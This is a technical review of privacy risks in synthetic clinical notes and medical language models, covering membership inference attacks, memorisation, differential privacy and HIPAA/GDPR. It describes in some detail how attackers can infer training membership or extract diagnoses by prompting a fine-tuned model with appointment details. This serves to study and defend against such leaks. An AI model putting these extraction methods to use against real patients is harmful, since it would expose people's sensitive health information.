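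Anyone who holds a patient's discharge summary already knows the diagnoses in it, so learning that it was in the training set often adds little. The danger is greatest when the attacker's record reveals nothing sensitive but membership in the training set does. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. A blood test does not show that someone has cancer, but everyone in that model's training set had it. Knolle also imagines a cancer patient who donates data to research, recovers, and years later pays more for insurance because the insurer has learned of the donation. Membership in a general collection such as MIMIC would reveal much less, mainly that the person was once a patient at a particular Boston hospital.

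The evidence on membership inference attacks comes from experiments in which researchers already know which records were used in training. They attack a model or a set of synthetic notes and count how often the attack correctly identifies whether a record was used.

### Attacker advantage

One common measure of success is:

attacker advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

An attack's advantage is its true positive rate (the share of members it flags) minus its false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack that flags 60% of members and 25% of non-members has an advantage of 0.35.

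That attack would be a poor way to search a large population. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and 1% of them are members. The attack flags 60 of the 100 members and 2,475 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 2.4% of the people it flags are members. It would be more useful against one person the attacker already had good reason to suspect. If that person had a 50% chance of being a member, a flag would raise the chance to 71%.

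Attacks with the same advantage can also differ greatly in how often the people they flag are members. An attack that flags 36% of members and 1% of non-members also has an advantage of 0.35, but in the same population 27% of the people it flags would be members. Many researchers therefore report how many members an attack finds at a low false positive rate. They also report AUC, here the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member.

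### A classifier that had seen only synthetic notes

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested whether training a classifier on synthetic notes protects the patients behind them. They used de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The experiment had four steps:

1. Extract key phrases from each real summary with two statistical programs, remove near-duplicates, and keep the phrases in their original order.
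2. Ask GPT-3.5 to write a 2,250-word description of a patient that contains those phrases in that order.
3. Train a classifier on the synthetic notes to assign the 50 most common ICD codes.
4. Give the classifier real notes, some of which were the source of its synthetic training notes (members) and some of which were not. Train a second model to tell the two groups apart from the classifier's 50 probabilities.

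The classifier was not trained on the real notes, so if its outputs differ between members and non-members, information about the members must have passed through the synthetic notes.

Each row below is for 4,033 training notes. The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5.

| Training notes | ICD micro F1 | Attacker advantage | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, up to 3,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
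| Synthetic, from 1,000 key phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 0.35 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Synthetic, from 500 key phrases | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Synthetic, from 250 key phrases | 0.66 | 0.32–0.34 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Real, up to 1,500 tokens | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The synthetic notes were nearly as useful as the real ones but gave patients very little extra protection. Sarkar and colleagues see this as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. An unusual combination of diseases and drugs helps a classifier assign the right codes but also makes the patient's note recognisable. Cutting the number of key phrases from 1,000 to 250 slightly reduced both the F1 score and the attacker's advantage.

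The synthetic notes compared well with the simplest alternative, shortening the real notes. Cutting real notes to 1,500 tokens gave a lower F1 than any of the synthetic sets and a slightly higher advantage. These differences are small enough that another run might change the order.

These synthetic notes were close to paraphrases, since each one followed a single real note phrase by phrase. The results are relevant to rephrased corpora but provide little evidence about notes written from a label alone.

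Sarkar and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on real notes. With 8,066 notes of up to 4,000 tokens, the attack's advantage was 0.47 and its AUC 0.79. De-identification offers no defence because the attack relies on clinical content, which de-identification is supposed to leave intact, rather than on names.

### How realistic the attack is

The experiment assumes a well-equipped attacker who has the patient's original note and can remove its identifiers. The attacker also knows how the hospital made its synthetic notes and can see the classifier's probability for every code.

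The test gave the attack a further advantage. A real attacker does not know who the members are, and would have to build an imitation of the target model and study how it treats its own training data. Sarkar and colleagues skipped this step by using Google's TensorFlow Privacy, which in effect gives the attack a perfect imitation to learn from. The tool trains the attack on the target model's own predictions for half of the 1,729 known members and 1,729 known non-members, tests it on the other half, and then swaps the halves.

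The results are therefore close to a worst case for this kind of attack, though a different kind could do better. Sarkar and colleagues recommend against publishing models with full access to their probabilities where membership is sensitive. A hospital could block this attack by returning only the predicted codes, but other attacks need only those codes.

### What released text gives away

If a hospital releases synthetic notes but keeps the generator and classifier private, an attacker has only the text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much such text reveals, using film reviews and news articles rather than clinical notes. They prepared 1,000 test passages, known as canaries, and planted about half of them in the training data, 12 times each. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each collection, had it write a synthetic collection of the same size,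 and tested how well an attack could identify the planted canaries.

Its most successful version counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word *b* follows word *a* as:

P(*b* | *a*) = (count of "*a b*" + 1) / (count of "*a*" + *V*)

*V* is the number of different words in the vocabulary. Suppose *V* is 9,800 and "retired" appears 200 times in a set of synthetic notes. If "retired beekeeper" never appears, its probability is 1 in 10,000. If training on a real beekeeper's note led the generator to write the phrase three times, the probability is 4 in 10,000. The attack multiplies such probabilities across the whole target passage, then compares the result with the average for four other generators, two of which trained on the passage.

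This attack reached an AUC of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. These rose slightly, to 0.74 and 0.68, when the planted passages were ordinary reviews and articles. An attacker with access to the generator's probabilities reached 0.91 to 0.999, so keeping the generator private helps a great deal. A passage had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the generator.

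Planting each passage 12 times makes the attack easier than it would be for a document that appears once. But clinicians often copy text from earlier notes into new ones, so a distinctive sentence about a long-term patient could easily appear a dozen times in a hospital's records.

Meeus and colleagues found that strings of improbable words in the training data were easy to detect with access to the generator but nearly impossible to detect from its output. The generator had memorised the strings but wrote nothing similar in response to ordinary prompts. Passages that began in a typical way and then became unusual were often easier to detect from the output. Many clinical notes follow this pattern, with a standard opening followed by one patient's particular history.

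### Tests on clinical text

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, ran a similar test on 604 discharge summaries from the i2b2 obesity collection. Each target note appeared only once in the training data. They were particularly interested in unusual patients, including those with at least eight of the conditions the collection records.

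When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned without formal privacy protection, an attacker with only the released text achieved an AUC of 0.62 for these patients. An attacker who could also run the generator on other data for comparison achieved 0.77 and found 28% of members with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

The first of these scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun and colleagues tried 32 ways of scoring each note and reported the one that turned out best, which they describe as a worst-case audit. Each test used 100 synthetic datasets, about half of them made with a target note. With so few datasets, the AUC of a scoring method that is no better than chance has a standard error of up to about 0.06, so the best of 32 such methods could easily reach 0.6. Chance is a much less likely explanation for 0.77. When they steered an unmodified model with information from the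 real notes instead of fine-tuning it, the best AUC for the same group was 0.58, which chance could produce.

Estignard, Ghannay and colleagues (2025), in *Évaluation de la confidentialité des textes cliniques synthétiques*, fine-tuned a generator on French clinical cases, then attacked the synthetic text by training another model on it. They describe the membership attacks as inconclusive, so the results do not show that the text was safe. They also looked for combinations of clinical features that appeared in both the real and the synthetic text. Based on some of these associations, they suggest that filtering the training cases could help protect privacy.

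### One real note in every prompt

A generator can also reveal real notes that it never trained on if a team includes them in its prompts as examples. The 2026 preprint *Membership Disclosure Evaluation for Synthetic Clinical Text Generated by LLM* compares two ways of supplying these examples. In the static method, every prompt contains the same one, two or three real notes. In the dynamic method, the examples change from prompt to prompt.

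The attack measures how similar each candidate note is to the synthetic notes, for instance by finding the closest match. The study reports its success as:

*M* = (F1 − *F*max) / (1 − *F*max)

Here *F*max is the F1 score from calling every candidate a member. If 30% of candidates are members, doing so gives a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1, so *F*max is 0.46. An attack with an F1 of 0.73 then has an *M* of 0.5, halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. Without this adjustment, an F1 of 0.46 might look like partial success.

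Risk was high when every prompt contained the same single note, and markedly lower when every prompt contained the same two or three notes. When the notes changed from prompt to prompt, *M* was about zero or slightly negative, regardless of how many notes each prompt contained.

This is probably because a note included in every prompt influences every synthetic note, and its traces accumulate. Similarly, one surgeon's style carried over into Cox and colleagues' synthetic operation notes.

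Reusing one note exposes one patient heavily, while drawing examples from 5,000 notes may spread the risk across thousands of patients, each of whom leaves a faint trace. The near-zero result suggests that these traces are too faint for this attack to detect. A more sensitive attack might find them, because similarity scores detected much less than word pairs did in the experiments by Meeus and colleagues. If a team needs a fixed example, it is safer to have a clinician write one about an invented patient.

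### How averages hide exposed patients

An AUC close to 0.5 does not mean that every patient is safe. Suppose a dataset has 127 members. An attack gives 12 of them a higher score than every non-member and does no better than chance on the other 115. Its overall AUC is:

(12 × 1 + 115 × 0.5) / 127 = 0.547

*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) describes 3,137 synthetic social-services notes whose prompts used 127 real notes as examples. The cutoff for its membership test was set at 0.55 before the test was run, so that it could not be adjusted to get a pass. An audit with this cutoff could approve a dataset even if the attack identified 12 people perfectly. The paper describes its cutoffs as triage rules rather than privacy guarantees.

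Knolle and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in medical AI. They studied classifiers for medical images, heart recordings and structured hospital records, so their results do not directly measure the risk from notes or synthetic text. For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They could then compare, for any one record, the models that had trained on it with those that had not. The AUC for that record is:

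AUC = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²))

*μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds confidence scores from models trained on the record, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are those from models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.8, the record's AUC is 0.96 when the means are 3.0 and 1.0, and 0.54 when they are 1.1 and 1.0. If almost every record in a dataset resembled the second example, the average AUC would hide a record like the first.

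In every dataset, the overall AUC was close to chance, but a small group of patients was highly vulnerable. Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*) that privacy has little meaning if it only works on average.

Larger models exposed more people. On a collection of skin images, no record had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a much larger one. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger model was also pretrained on over 14 million ordinary images and used higher-resolution images.

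Small groups were often over-represented among the most vulnerable records. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common in the most vulnerable 1% of records than in the whole dataset, and patients with cancer were 18% more common. Some patients in this dataset remained vulnerable even when the attacker knew only basic information such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. This makes the attack more realistic than one that requires a complete record.

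It is hard to predict which individuals a synthetic dataset will expose. Sun and colleagues found that the vulnerable records changed from one generator to another, and that no feature of a record, such as its length or unusual wording, reliably identified them. A hospital would therefore have to test each release, because removing its strangest notes would not ensure that the rest are safe.

### Why similarity checks are weak evidence

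Many teams check privacy by measuring how close their synthetic notes are to real ones. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports such a check on notes generated from MIMIC data. The researchers represented each note as a list of numbers, then measured the distance to the nearest training notes from both the synthetic notes and real notes that the generator had not trained on. On average, the synthetic notes were further from the training notes than the unseen real notes were. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and plan to test planted passages.

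The comparison can rule out wholesale copying, but a synthetic note may be far from every real note just because it is written in a language model's style. Unused real notes share the hospital's templates and abbreviations with the training notes, which brings them closer without revealing anything about a patient. A paraphrase could also pass if it changed all the wording but kept a rare combination of illnesses. An average distance has the same weakness as an average AUC, since one copied note among 10,000 would barely change it.

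The film-review experiment shows that an attack can work with very little copying. For one set of 50-word planted passages, the synthetic text contained an average of 29.6 of each passage's word pairs when the generator had trained on the passage and 28.0 when it had not. The average for eight-word sequences was 0.1 in both cases. A search for copied sentences would have found almost nothing, but the word-pair attack had an AUC of 0.76 on these passages.

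Similarity checks can also raise false alarms. If a synthetic note mentions a John Smith with diabetes, it will match a real patient somewhere, even if the generator invented him. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, call such coincidences phantom disclosures. In a set of financial documents, 271 of 763 apparent matches with personal data were phantoms.

Their solution is to assign each record at random either to the generator's training set or to a held-out set, and look for rare details from both in the synthetic text. A match with a held-out record must be a coincidence or come from something the model learned elsewhere. Suppose a hospital splits its notes in half and finds 70 matches, each with a different patient, of which 40 are in the training half. If the generator had revealed nothing, about 35 would be expected there. At the 5% significance level, the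 test reports a leak only if the number in the training half is at least:

35 + √(½ × 70 × ln 20) = 45.2

Forty matches are therefore consistent with coincidence, while 46 would be evidence of a leak. A result below the threshold does not prove the notes are safe, because the test covers only the kinds of detail the auditor chose to look for. The hospital also has to set aside the held-out notes before building the generator, since a fair comparison requires real notes the generator has never used.

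## What models trained on patient notes memorise, and formal privacy limits

An attacker using membership inference learns only that a patient's record was used to build a model or dataset. If a model has memorised the record, someone who knows a few facts about the patient may be able to get the model to reproduce the rest. Differential privacy restricts both attacks by putting a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. If each note counts as a separate record, the guarantee is weaker for a patient with many notes than if all of that patient's notes count as one record.

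### Prompting a model with appointment details

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The notes still contained patients' names. The researchers then gave the model facts that various people might know about a patient and had it write a note.

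| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Mean AUC for six diagnoses | Difference from patients outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus part of the medication list | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice | Billing staff, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.22 |

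Two higher levels add text from the patient's latest note, as if part of the record had leaked. On average, the model copied 4.8% of each output word for word from the patient's own notes at the lowest level and 85.6% at the highest.

The last column of the table is needed because a model can guess a diagnosis without having memorised anything. Depression is common, for instance, and a patient's age and sex make some conditions more likely. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, Ronaghi and colleagues chose 100 patients with the diagnosis and 100 without it from the training set, and the same numbers from patients whose notes the model had never seen. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model does better on the training patients, the likely reason is that it trained on their notes. (The matching by sex was poor for HIV, so that comparison is less secure.)

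With public facts alone, the model recovered diagnoses at about chance level. With appointment details, its AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, both about 0.3 higher than for the matched outsiders, but only 0.58 for depression. With these details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one run of 30 tokens from the patient's own notes. These outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, although the prompt described only the latest visit.

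The AUCs exclude outputs that did not refer to the diagnosis, leaving only 76 of 200 for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. The scores correspond to about 58 correct disclosures among the 101 training patients who had had an abortion, and about 31 among the 91 with HIV. The model wrongly attributed an abortion to about one patient and HIV to none. An attacker would learn nothing about many patients, but could usually trust what the model disclosed about the others.

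### Template text and copied passages

The 95.9% figure overstates the harm, because much of the matching text reveals nothing about anyone. Template text, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient does not have, made up 36% of the matching tokens. Of the matching passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

Repetition within one patient's record is more dangerous. Among passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. When clinicians copy text forward, the model has more chances to memorise it.

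Training on the notes three times probably also increased leakage. The model's error on other patients' notes was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, and rose to 0.447 by the third, while its error on the training notes fell from 0.192 to 0.112. By this measure, the later passes fitted the model more closely to the training notes without improving its performance on others. The researchers report leakage only for the final version, so it is unclear how much less the model would have leaked after one pass.

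### What carries over to note generators

A generator fine-tuned on hospital notes also learns by predicting the next word, and its training notes contain the same kind of copied passages. A hospital that lets outsiders prompt such a generator should assume that one prompt can extract text from several of a patient's notes.

The appointment attack would not work directly on a generator trained on MIMIC, because the notes contain no names to put in a prompt. An unusual medical history might work in place of a name, but Ronaghi and colleagues tested only notes with names. An attacker who has only a set of released synthetic notes cannot choose the prompt. Prompts that give a few labels resemble the lowest level in the experiment, where the model copied little, while prompts made of key phrases from a real note are closer to the levels with leaked text.

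The rates do not carry over to other groups of patients either. Every patient in the training set had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, and about half of the test patients had the diagnosis in question. If only 7.8% of the people an attacker asked about had had an abortion, as in the training set, and the error rates stayed the same, about 83% of the model's abortion disclosures would be correct, compared with 98% in the experiment. The 83% estimate is very rough because it depends on a single false alarm.

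### The definition of differential privacy

Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator. Let *D* and *D*′ be two collections of notes that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*:

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Suppose *S* is the event that the generator writes "retired beekeeper", which has a 1% chance of happening when the real beekeeper's note is absent from the training set. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the chance is at most 2.7% when the note is present, so an attacker learns little from seeing the phrase. With ε = 8, the multiplier is 2,981, and the formula allows a chance of nearly 100%.

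The term δ allows a small probability of failure. It has to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen patient's whole record would qualify as private.

The guarantee also covers any later use of the privately trained model that does not involve the real notes again. A hospital can therefore generate a million synthetic notes from the model without weakening the guarantee.

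### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes how a model learns from each batch of notes:

1. Draw a random batch.
2. For each note separately, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that says how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that note better.
3. Clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*.
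4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the model.
6. Keep a running total of the privacy loss, and stop before it exceeds the chosen ε.

For example, let *C* be 1 and suppose the model has only two parameters. An unusual note has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). A routine note with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Clipping therefore reduces the unusual note's influence from ten times that of the routine note to twice.

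With σ = 1, the noise is about as large as the largest contribution a single note can make, so it is hard to tell whether that note was in the training data. If 500 notes push the model in the same direction, their total is far larger than the noise. The model therefore learns what many notes have in common and tends to miss what only a few contain. This is good for privacy but bad for augmentation, because people often want synthetic notes when only a few patients, say six, have a disease.

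### Fourteen notes from one patient

Most implementations of DP-SGD treat each training example as one record. Patients in the family-practice collection had 14 notes on average, and one had 151. Removing a patient from the training set means removing all of that patient's notes, and each removal can change the probabilities by another factor of e^ε. If ε is 1 per note, the bound for a patient with 14 notes is:

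e^1 × e^1 × … × e^1 = e^14 ≈ 1.2 million

In other words, ε is 14 for the patient. The failure term grows as well. If δ is 1 in 100,000 per note, it becomes:

δ × (1 + e + e² + … + e¹³) ≈ 7

A probability cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 7 places no limit on it. The model may still leak very little about this patient, but there is no longer a mathematical guarantee of that.

A hospital can make the patient the protected unit by combining all of a patient's notes into one gradient before clipping it. The 14 notes together then have no more influence than one note had before, so the model learns less from the same collection. This still does not protect information about the patient in other people's notes, for example in a family history.

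The guarantee also depends on the training code. If a program cuts long notes into chunks and clips each chunk's gradient separately, the guarantee covers individual chunks rather than whole notes. If it clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, the usual calculation of ε no longer applies. Miranda, Dunstan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Risks in Synthetic Clinical Text Generation in Spanish*, showed that memorisation gets worse when training does not fully meet the conditions for the guarantee, and that synthetic clinical reports are then more likely to leak personal information. Planting invented identifiers in the training notes and checking whether the generator reproduces them is therefore worthwhile, even when the generator has a stated ε.

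### Protecting the terms as well as the text

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* describes Term2Note, a system that writes full-length discharge summaries from lists of medical terms. Private training of the generator would not be enough here, because the lists themselves come from real notes. In a large sample of MIMIC-IV, more than half of the notes contained a term that appeared in no other note. Term2Note therefore protects the terms separately:

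1. Split each source note into up to six sections and find the terms in each that belong to SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary.
2. Convert each section's terms into an embedding, add random noise, and have a version of GPT-2 turn the result back into a list of terms.
3. Have a 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 122,000 other notes with DP-SGD, write each section from its new list.
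4. Write several versions of the note and keep the one with the lowest perplexity.

The terms come from one set of notes and the generator is trained on a separate set, so each note goes through only one private step. The overall ε is therefore the larger of the two steps' values, not their sum. The researchers state that this guarantee applies to notes, not patients.

To test usefulness, they trained a classifier to assign broad groups of ICD codes and scored it on real notes. In the private rows below, the stated ε applies to both the terms and the text.

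| Training notes | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Macro AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.570 | 0.308 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, no privacy limit | 0.492 | 0.219 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.523 | 0.265 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 0.548 | 0.290 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 0.519 | 0.231 | 0.51 |

This table is poor evidence for the researchers' claim that performance is comparable to that of real notes. Adding privacy noise appears to improve F1, which is hard to believe. There were only 204 notes, split five ways for cross-validation, and micro F1 varied by several points between splits. The macro AUC of about 0.50 in the last column is more worrying, because it means that, averaged over the code groups, the classifier ranked patients no better than chance. It could reach a micro F1 above 0.5 largely by learning which groups are common.

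The noisy terms may explain part of this. In one published example, the original list includes "laparoscopic" and "incisions", and the private version has "chronic low back pain" and "referred to cardiac surgery" instead. The new list describes a different patient, so if the synthetic note keeps the original patient's codes, it introduces label noise.

In a larger test with over 36,000 training notes, a model wrote the hospital-course section of real discharge summaries. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the clinician's version, was 27.3 after training on real notes and 15.7 after training on synthetic ones with an ε of 8 for the text. It was lower still, at 13.1, after training on synthetic notes made without a privacy limit, so most of the loss seems to come from the synthetic text rather than the privacy noise.

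Physicians who reviewed synthetic notes generated under differential privacy with ε = 5 found many of them plausible. One saw no clinical problem in 45% of the notes. Another found serious mistakes, such as a description of omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as an antibiotic.

The privacy results are more encouraging. The researchers planted five invented sets of personal details in the training notes, 100 times each. The generator reproduced three when trained without differential privacy and none when trained with ε = 8. By the reasoning above, 100 copies raise the formal bound to 800, which guarantees nothing. Private training can evidently protect more than the bound implies, although five planted passages are too few to measure how much more.

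### Identifiers that reappear at ε = 1

In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked identifiers in models' ordinary output. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 i2b2 notes, then prompted them with key phrases from each note, with identifiers removed. They counted a real note as affected if one of its identifiers reappeared in the synthetic notes based on it. The i2b2 notes' identifiers are realistic substitutes, so the experiment exposed no actual patient. The table gives the average number of affected notes over three runs, using the shorter of two prompt settings.

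| Privacy limit | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| ε = 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| ε = 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| None | 29 | 25 | 49 |

Stricter privacy clearly reduced the number for GPT-2, but even the strictest limit made almost no difference for Llama 3.1. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned many of these words in pretraining. They also point out that the guarantee applies to whole records and does not stop a particular word from appearing.

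Some of the matches may be coincidences rather than leaks. One real note says that the patient works at "Alaska Air", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which it could easily have guessed because the prompt still contained the word "Alaska". The study did not give the same prompts to a model that had never trained on the notes, so it cannot separate leaks from coincidences. Coincidences would also produce a steady count like the one for Llama 3.1.

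More fundamentally, the value of ε is a privacy guarantee for the fine-tuned model but not for the synthetic notes, because the key phrases come straight from real notes with no noise added. When the researchers left identifiers in the prompts in a further test, the number of affected notes rose to between 257 and 323 for the two Llama models. In that test, the prompts were a much bigger source of leaks than the training.

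Sarkar and colleagues did not train a downstream model on their notes. They report that an earlier study, *Controllable Synthetic Clinical Note Generation with Privacy Guarantees* (2024), compared ε values of 2, 4 and 6 with no limit on ε and found no clear relationship between ε and the success of membership inference attacks. Small experiments like these can easily miss a moderate effect.

### What synthetic text costs before any privacy noise

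*Instruction-Tuning LLaMA for Synthetic Medical Note Generation in Swedish and English* (Kiefer, Alabi and colleagues, 2025) did not use differential privacy, so its results show how much usefulness is lost just by replacing real notes with synthetic ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a note from descriptions of its ICD codes. They then trained ICD-coding models on either real or synthetic notes and tested them on 19,802 real notes in English and 32,027 in Swedish.

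| Collection | Training notes | Micro F1, real | Micro F1, synthetic | Macro F1, real | Macro F1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, large | 89,098 | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.228 | 0.159 |
| MIMIC-IV, small | 13,378 | 0.482 | 0.376 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Swedish, large | 237,968 | 0.602 | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.143 |
| Swedish, small | 47,783 | 0.524 | 0.459 | 0.150 | 0.082 |

Real notes were better every time, and the relative loss from using synthetic notes was greater in macro F1, so performance fell most on rare codes. The large synthetic sets outperformed the small real ones in micro F1, although in Swedish their macro F1 was slightly lower. A large synthetic set can therefore help an outside team that only has access to synthetic notes, but the hospital still needs a large collection of real notes to train the generator.

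Kiefer and colleagues attribute the loss to repetitions, invented facts and odd phrasing in the synthetic text. To test this, they replaced words at random in real notes and retrained the coding model. Replacing 20% of the words in every note gave results most like those from synthetic notes. Replacing words in only some of the notes gave a poorer match, which suggests that the faults are spread throughout the synthetic text.

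The match does not show what the faults are, because a generator that leaves out one of the 15 or so codes in each prompt would also weaken the link between text and labels, and might produce a similar curve. The synthetic notes in the small MIMIC set contained 233,845 distinct tokens, compared with 96,380 in the real ones. The researchers first took this as a sign of variety, then concluded that some of it may be noise.

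Testing a private generator on collections of this size would show much more clearly how much usefulness is lost at a given ε. Ramesh, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* that earlier, simpler evaluations had missed problems with the usefulness, privacy and fairness of private synthetic text.

### From ε to the chance of re-identification

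A hospital deciding whether to release notes needs to know how likely an attacker is to identify someone, which ε does not give directly. If an attacker has a chance *b* of guessing correctly without the release, differential privacy limits the chance with the release to at most e^ε × *b* + δ. If *b* is 1%, the limit is about 2.7% for ε = 1. For ε = 8, the formula gives a number above 1, and even a tighter version gives a limit above 99.9%.

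Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show that such calculations can greatly exaggerate the risk. A single pair of values for ε and δ leaves out most of what the hospital knows about the noise it added. They use a full curve instead. For the best possible membership attack, let *f*(α) be the smallest share of members that it can miss with a false positive rate of α. Then:

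chance of success ≤ 1 − *f*(*b*)

The same limit applies whether the attacker is trying to single out a record, infer a diagnosis or reconstruct the data.

If a hospital publishes one statistic and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the most that one record can change the statistic, ε is about 4.4 when δ is 1 in 100,000. For an attacker with a 1% baseline, the simple formula gives a limit of about 80%, while the full curve gives 9%. The protected unit here is one record, so if the patient contributed four, the limit from the full curve would be 95%.

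Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has an ε of 10.6. In the worst case, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points under a standard analysis, but by at most 52 under theirs. The rise is less than 0.001 points if the attacker is guessing whether someone has a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. They also found that setting the noise by risk instead of by ε required about 20% less noise. This raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

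These limits assume an attacker who already knows every other record, so the risk from a realistic attacker should be lower. However, this method would require developers of clinical generators to publish the details of their noise and training, because ε and δ alone are not enough to reconstruct the curve.

### HIPAA and the GDPR

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR exempts a note because a model wrote it, and neither sets an acceptable ε. HIPAA allows two routes to de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under the other, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. Safe Harbor's list includes names, most dates and any other unique identifying characteristic, so Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their synthetic notes do not comply, even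 those from privately trained models. A limit on re-identification risk would be more useful to an expert following the second route. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but a note is anonymous only if no means reasonably likely to be used, including combining it with other data, could identify a person. A note about a wholly invented patient would normally fall outside both laws, but a close paraphrase of a real patient's discharge summary might not, even without a name, because an unusual history could identify the patient. Under the GDPR, training a generator on identifiable notes also counts as processing personal data, even if the notes it writes are anonymous.
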